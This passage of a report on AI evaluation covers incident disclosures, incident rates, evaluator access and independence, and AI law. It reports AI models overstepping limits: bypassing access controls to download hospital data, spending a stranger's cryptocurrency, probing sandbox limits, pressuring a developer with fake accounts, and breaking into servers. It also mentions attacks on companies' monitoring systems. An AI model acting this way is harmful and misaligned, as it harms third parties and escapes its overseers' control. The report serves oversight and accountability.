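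METR's review of the misalignment section carries less weight as independent evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's own internal report.

### What incidents add

Incidents are evidence of what models do when nobody has asked them to cause harm. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for disclosing such incidents, starting with six. A month later OpenAI had published 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

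In one case from June, a government website blocked an internal model that was doing a research task. The model found a way past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning contained several questions about whether this was ethical. In another case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something to finish its task, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

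A hacking test could have shown that these models were able to get past access controls, but not that they would do so unasked, during ordinary research, after doubting whether they had permission. The hospital case also exposed a weakness in training, because the AI model that graded the work marked some of the responses correct, and rewarding such behaviour makes it more likely to happen again.

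Persistence is another trait that ordinary scores don't capture, because on a benchmark it would show up only as a higher score. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes an internal model that often kept looking for ways around the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

Some incidents happen during testing. In the cyber test that led AISI to pause its riskiest work, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the tests. In September, AISI published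 simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Incidents can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. A model that believed this would have thought it was attacking a practice target. OpenAI's cases are stronger evidence of a willingness to break rules, because those models wrote down their doubts and carried on.

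### Why 19 cases are not a rate

An incident rate needs a denominator, such as the hours that agents ran. OpenAI's figures on its own researchers imply that each ran about 1.8 times as many agent workdays in October as in mid-August. If agents misbehaved equally often per workday, the number of incidents would also have risen 1.8-fold, and a reader who saw only the raw count would have thought the models were behaving worse.

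The count also depends on how thoroughly a company looks for cases. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, but the company found or disclosed them months later. It has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should uncover more cases. It has also blocked live internet access during training and tests, which should prevent some. Both changes will affect future counts even if the models' tendencies stay the same.

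Anthropic reported finding three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth that the first search had missed, and widened the search to 481 million transcripts. The wider search found the same four incidents, or one in 120 million transcripts, and nothing else as serious.

The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, although the models did nothing different. Most of the added transcripts came from work in which such an incident was much less likely. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model could reach a real system it had no permission to enter. The wider search is still reassuring about what Anthropic might have missed. If the search had only a 50% chance of catching each incident, it would have found all four again 6% of the time. But Anthropic already knew what those four looked like,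 and a different type of misbehaviour might be harder to spot.

Comparing companies by their counts is even less reliable. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, 13 of them from the Mythos Preview card, and three from an OpenAI post. METR relied mostly on public reports and could not rule out much worse incidents that companies had missed or kept quiet, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehaved seven times as often as OpenAI's.

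A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found some of Anthropic's August disclosures alarming but still considered the document a moderately positive sign, assuming the company had not left out the worst. If readers instead count each disclosure against the company that made it, companies will have less reason to investigate.

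### Early warning or exaggeration?

The main argument for watching capability trends is that a developer can measure a model's abilities before releasing it, whereas incidents can be counted only after something has gone wrong. The OECD's incident monitor similarly distinguishes hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, from incidents, in which harm has occurred. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classified OpenAI's warning as a hazard. Five months later, Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's cyber ranges.

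A model's capabilities are only one factor in the risk it poses. AISI cautions that its results don't show how cyber abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems, and that cost, delays and the difficulty of integrating AI can limit what a model achieves in practice. Defenders also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. Reading sixfold yearly growth in cyber horizons as sixfold growth in successful attacks almost certainly exaggerates the danger.

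Safeguards are less reassuring than defences because they protect against a given ability only for a while. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of an ability and when attackers can easily use it. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, trail the best closed models by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the buffer lasts only about one to one and a half doublings. Software vendors and hospitals can't do much in that time unless they start when the closed model's results come out.

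Capability trends are therefore a good guide to when defenders should prepare for misuse, but a poor guide to how much harm will follow. They are much less useful as a warning of misalignment. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of incidents, and OpenAI's cases were found by searching through what its models had already done. A capability chart can show that such behaviour would do more damage in a stronger model, but not whether the model is more likely to try it.

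## How independent are the evaluators, and what do they not see?

The company that built a model holds most of the evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use, such as its raw written reasoning and the logs of its work. Evaluators see that evidence only if the company shares it, and they often need its permission to publish what they learn. The main evaluators also all depend on AI companies for free use of models, research funding, subscriptions or early access.

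### What each grade of access allows

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What customers get | Unreleased models, and abilities that safeguards block |
| Testing before release | What a nearly finished model can do, sometimes with safeguards off | How the company trained the model and how its staff use it |
| Review of an internal report | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions | Evidence the developer left out |
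| Internal models with their raw reasoning | What the company's strongest models can do, and how they reason | Most of the company's other records |
| Staff-like access | How the company uses and monitors its models, and how fast its research is moving | Whatever the company withholds, or has never measured |

Evaluators can test a model through its public interface without the developer's agreement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. The three that METR wrote without company involvement all cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. But results from public-interface testing come at least a week or two after customers start using the model.

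Testing before release can affect whether and how a developer releases a model. But the developer supplies the model and sets the schedule, and outside testers typically get little time and limited technical information. When METR, then called ARC Evals, first tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the laboratories. METR later said that nobody should count that work as an audit.

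Reviewing a developer's report is quicker than repeating the tests, but the reviewer has to trust the report's evidence. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR said its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

Tests of released models also miss models a company keeps for internal use, such as Anthropic's Model 2. For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. The assessment covered only the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

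The deepest access so far is at Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

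Inside access lets evaluators test systems that customers can't reach. METR's *Updates* page describes two examples from 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In the other, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

Deeper access does not necessarily bring faster results. In November, METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it was judging the models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier. That gap is about as long as the latest doubling time for METR's time horizon, 3.6 months. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the models Anthropic was using by the time the public read it.

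Evaluators also lack some of the methods they need, so even one working inside a company would still have to work out what to measure. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

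### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Publication terms varied widely in 2026, even between METR and a single company. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote private reports for each of the four companies. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement.

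Jurkovic and colleagues' October review of Anthropic's misalignment section was done under much stricter terms. Anthropic could remove any part of the review or veto it. It did neither, though METR made small changes to the wording and method after the company's comments.

METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. The statement's transparency terms allowed METR to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything from the November assessment of AI-accelerated research, and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic could still redact any non-public information.

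The terms Anthropic announced for the embedded team are better for METR. As InternetUA quotes them, Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

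| Work | What the developer could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Approve which non-public evidence appeared | Withheld nothing else important, except where the report says so |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section | Veto the review or redact any of it | Redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration | Redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
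| Embedded team at Anthropic | Redact within fixed categories | |

Much depends on how Anthropic interprets the new categories. It redacted material from the November assessment to avoid helping other developers, and some of that material might count as information about model architectures.

An evaluator's right to say that something is missing matters because redaction can change the balance of the evidence. If an evaluator has six reassuring findings and four worrying ones, and the company removes three of the worrying ones, readers see six against one. If the evaluator discloses that the company removed important evidence, readers know not to rely on that balance, even if they can't tell which way the missing evidence pointed.

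A veto is harder to allow for, because the public may never learn about a review that a company blocks. Jurkovic and colleagues' statement that Anthropic removed nothing is good evidence about that review, but not about how often companies have blocked others.

An evaluator who has seen the full document can also judge its redactions. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including scope.

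Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can tell one another. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. These levels apply to information about unreleased models, METR's funding and its relationships with laboratories. Some METR staff may therefore know things that would change a colleague's forecast but be unable to share them. For example, Cotra's calculation of how much AI speeds up researchers used only the public version of the November assessment.

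Companies have some reason to be careful about what they share, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

### Money and personal ties

The best-known funding dispute concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. OpenAI paid for it, but Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Some mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted it should have pushed harder for transparency.

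OpenAI also owned the original problems and had access to most of the solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems as a check. A developer could benefit from such access without breaking that promise, for instance by learning which kinds of mathematics to focus on in training.

Google DeepMind's funding of the research behind the ECI is less worrying, since outsiders can check the index by refitting the published formula to the published scores. They can't check FrontierMath this way, because most of its problems are private.

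METR has stricter funding rules. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by frontier companies' employees. Its donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, used to work at OpenAI and sold their shares in the company to reduce the conflict of interest.

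METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably pay for much of the computing that companies now give it for free. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

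The objection about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss its examiners. The personal ties are harder to judge. The field is small, and people who can find flaws in a frontier laboratory's safety case have often worked at such a laboratory or know people who do.

Evaluators also have ties to one another. AISI helps fund METR, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a main author of the ECI paper, now works there. When two evaluators agree, their conclusions may be less independent than they look.

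The government institutes have political interests instead. CAISI, the US testing centre, compares American models with Chinese ones for an administration that wants the United States to stay ahead.

### Has anyone shown that the results are biased?

There is no clear public case of an evaluator changing a result to please a company, and several published results went against the interests of a funder or partner. For example, OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and announced that an early version of o3 had scored over 25% on it. Epoch tested the released version in April 2025 and published a score of about 10%. The two tests used different model versions, computing budgets and sets of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong.

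METR has also criticised its partners in public. In its May review of Anthropic's case that AI-automated research posed a very low risk, METR (2026) objected to a survey of how staff used the model, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier. That gap was longer than most other estimates, and it suited CAISI's government. But the LessWrong analysis found a similar gap on private benchmarks, so CAISI's choice of tests is enough to explain its longer estimate.

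These cases make a large bias unlikely, but the measurements are too noisy to rule out a small one. If METR inflated one company's time horizons by 20%, nobody could tell from the chart, because horizons are typically uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Even someone who knew every model's true ability would need about 60 models from that company and 60 from its rivals to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

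Bias is more likely to enter through an evaluator's choices than through incorrect scores. An evaluator that wants to be invited back might study a question less awkward for the company, accept milder wording, or interpret an ambiguous result in the company's favor. Comparing published scores would not reveal such choices.

### Models and tests that the public can't see

Missing results are easier to demonstrate than biased ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no published time horizon in the summer of 2026. None of the 15 reports METR lists covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report. The list also has a seven-month gap between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

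Even if the gaps in METR's chart are due to limited staff, leaving out a model that would have set a record makes progress look slower until METR measures another that is at least as good. METR can also partner only with developers that cooperate, so the public knows least about those that don't.

AISI's trends report does not name the models it compares. Readers can see that one system took 40 times as long to jailbreak as another, but not which company built either. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate with an institute that can't compel them. It also prevents customers from choosing the safer system and other testers from checking the result.

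In early November, The Information reported that the US administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model that went through the process was tested rigorously or only as a formality.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also rely on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts.

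OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a July incident in which its agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

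The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A company can have legitimate secrets that an employee shouldn't share even with an evaluator it has invited, and it can also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for being too frank. The messages would help show which happened here, but neither side has published them.

Whatever the answer, employees who aren't sure what they may tell METR will probably say less. The three wrote that they feared that messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement. But the two organisations continued to cooperate, and METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring systems on 22 October, about two weeks later.

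### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent third-party evaluators were involved.

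The law doesn't require an outside check, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outsider was involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security information from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions.

SB 53 partly covers internal models. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days. These submissions go to the state, not to the public.

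The law also prohibits retaliation against employees who work on such risks and report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. It does not include outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

The EU's AI Act goes further on testing but requires developers to publish little. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. It must keep technical documents for regulators, but the main thing it must publish is a summary of its training data. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

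Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. A model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would be well above the EU's threshold but would not count as a frontier model in California.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. The code says evaluators should have appropriate access, but doesn't make clear what that means in practice.

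Most of the evidence used to track AI progress still depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. Neither law requires a developer to publish benchmark scores, pretraining loss or the share of its research that AI leads, or to let METR measure its models' time horizons. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. However, a company can back out of a pledge more easily than a legal duty.
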